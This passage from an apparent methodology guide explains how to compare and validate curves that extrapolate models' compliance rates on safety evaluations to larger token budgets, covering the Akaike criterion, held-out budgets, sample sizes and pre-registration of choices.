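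An evaluator can compare equations by their maximised likelihoods, with a penalty for each extra parameter. The Akaike information criterion does this by calculating $2m - 2\ln\hat{\mathcal{L}}$, where $m$ is the number of fitted parameters and $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ is the maximised likelihood. Lower values are better. Without the penalty, a curve with a plateau or a turn would always fit at least as well as the plain logistic, which is a special case of both.

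In the worked example, the comparison cannot distinguish the power law from the logistic. Both have two parameters, and the observed counts are only about 1% more probable under the best power law than under the best logistic. If the true rates were exactly those observed, it would take about 40,000 prompts at each budget to get even moderate evidence for one over the other. Testing a wider range of budgets is a far more efficient way to separate them.

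A good fit also doesn't show what the curve measures. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* fits an S-shaped curve to the chance that a reasoning model acting as a judge returns any valid verdict within a token cap. That curve describes truncation, not refusal, but a safety score distorted by truncation could follow a similar one.

### Holding out the largest budget

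The most direct way to test an extrapolation is to fit each equation without the largest budget, predict the rate at that budget, and compare the prediction with the measured rate. Researchers who study training compute do this routinely. *Skaling* (2026) holds out the eight largest training runs by compute in each group and predicts them from the smaller ones. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times the largest budget in the fit. Two different equations both predicted this accuracy with an average error below three percentage points, so an accurate prediction at that distance may not show which equation is right.

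A curve that predicts well in one setting may not do so in another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted two kinds of curve to performance during reinforcement learning and tested how well they predicted later stages of training. The reliability of the predictions varied with the training data and the subject of the test.

In the worked example, when both curves are fitted to only the three smaller budgets, the power law predicts 28.2% compliance at 16,384 tokens and the logistic predicts 27.1%. The observed 28% is consistent with both, but counts against the assumption that compliance stays at 20%. That assumption is a useful baseline because a fitted equation that predicts no better than it does has no predictive value. However, a test at four times the fitted range does little to support a prediction at sixteen times.

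Moving the held-out budget to 262,144 tokens would help less than the gap between the predictions of 55% and 47% suggests. With 200 prompts per budget, the fitted curves are too uncertain for an eight-point difference to distinguish them, and even with 2,000 their prediction intervals would overlap slightly. A result near 23% would be much more informative because it would be strong evidence against both curves.

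The evaluator should choose the equations and the held-out budget before seeing the results, because with five shapes and several ranges to try, one combination will probably predict well by luck. The evaluator should also report every equation's prediction and interval, including those that failed. If the largest budget the evaluator can run is 16,384 tokens, the fitted curve should stop there on the plot.
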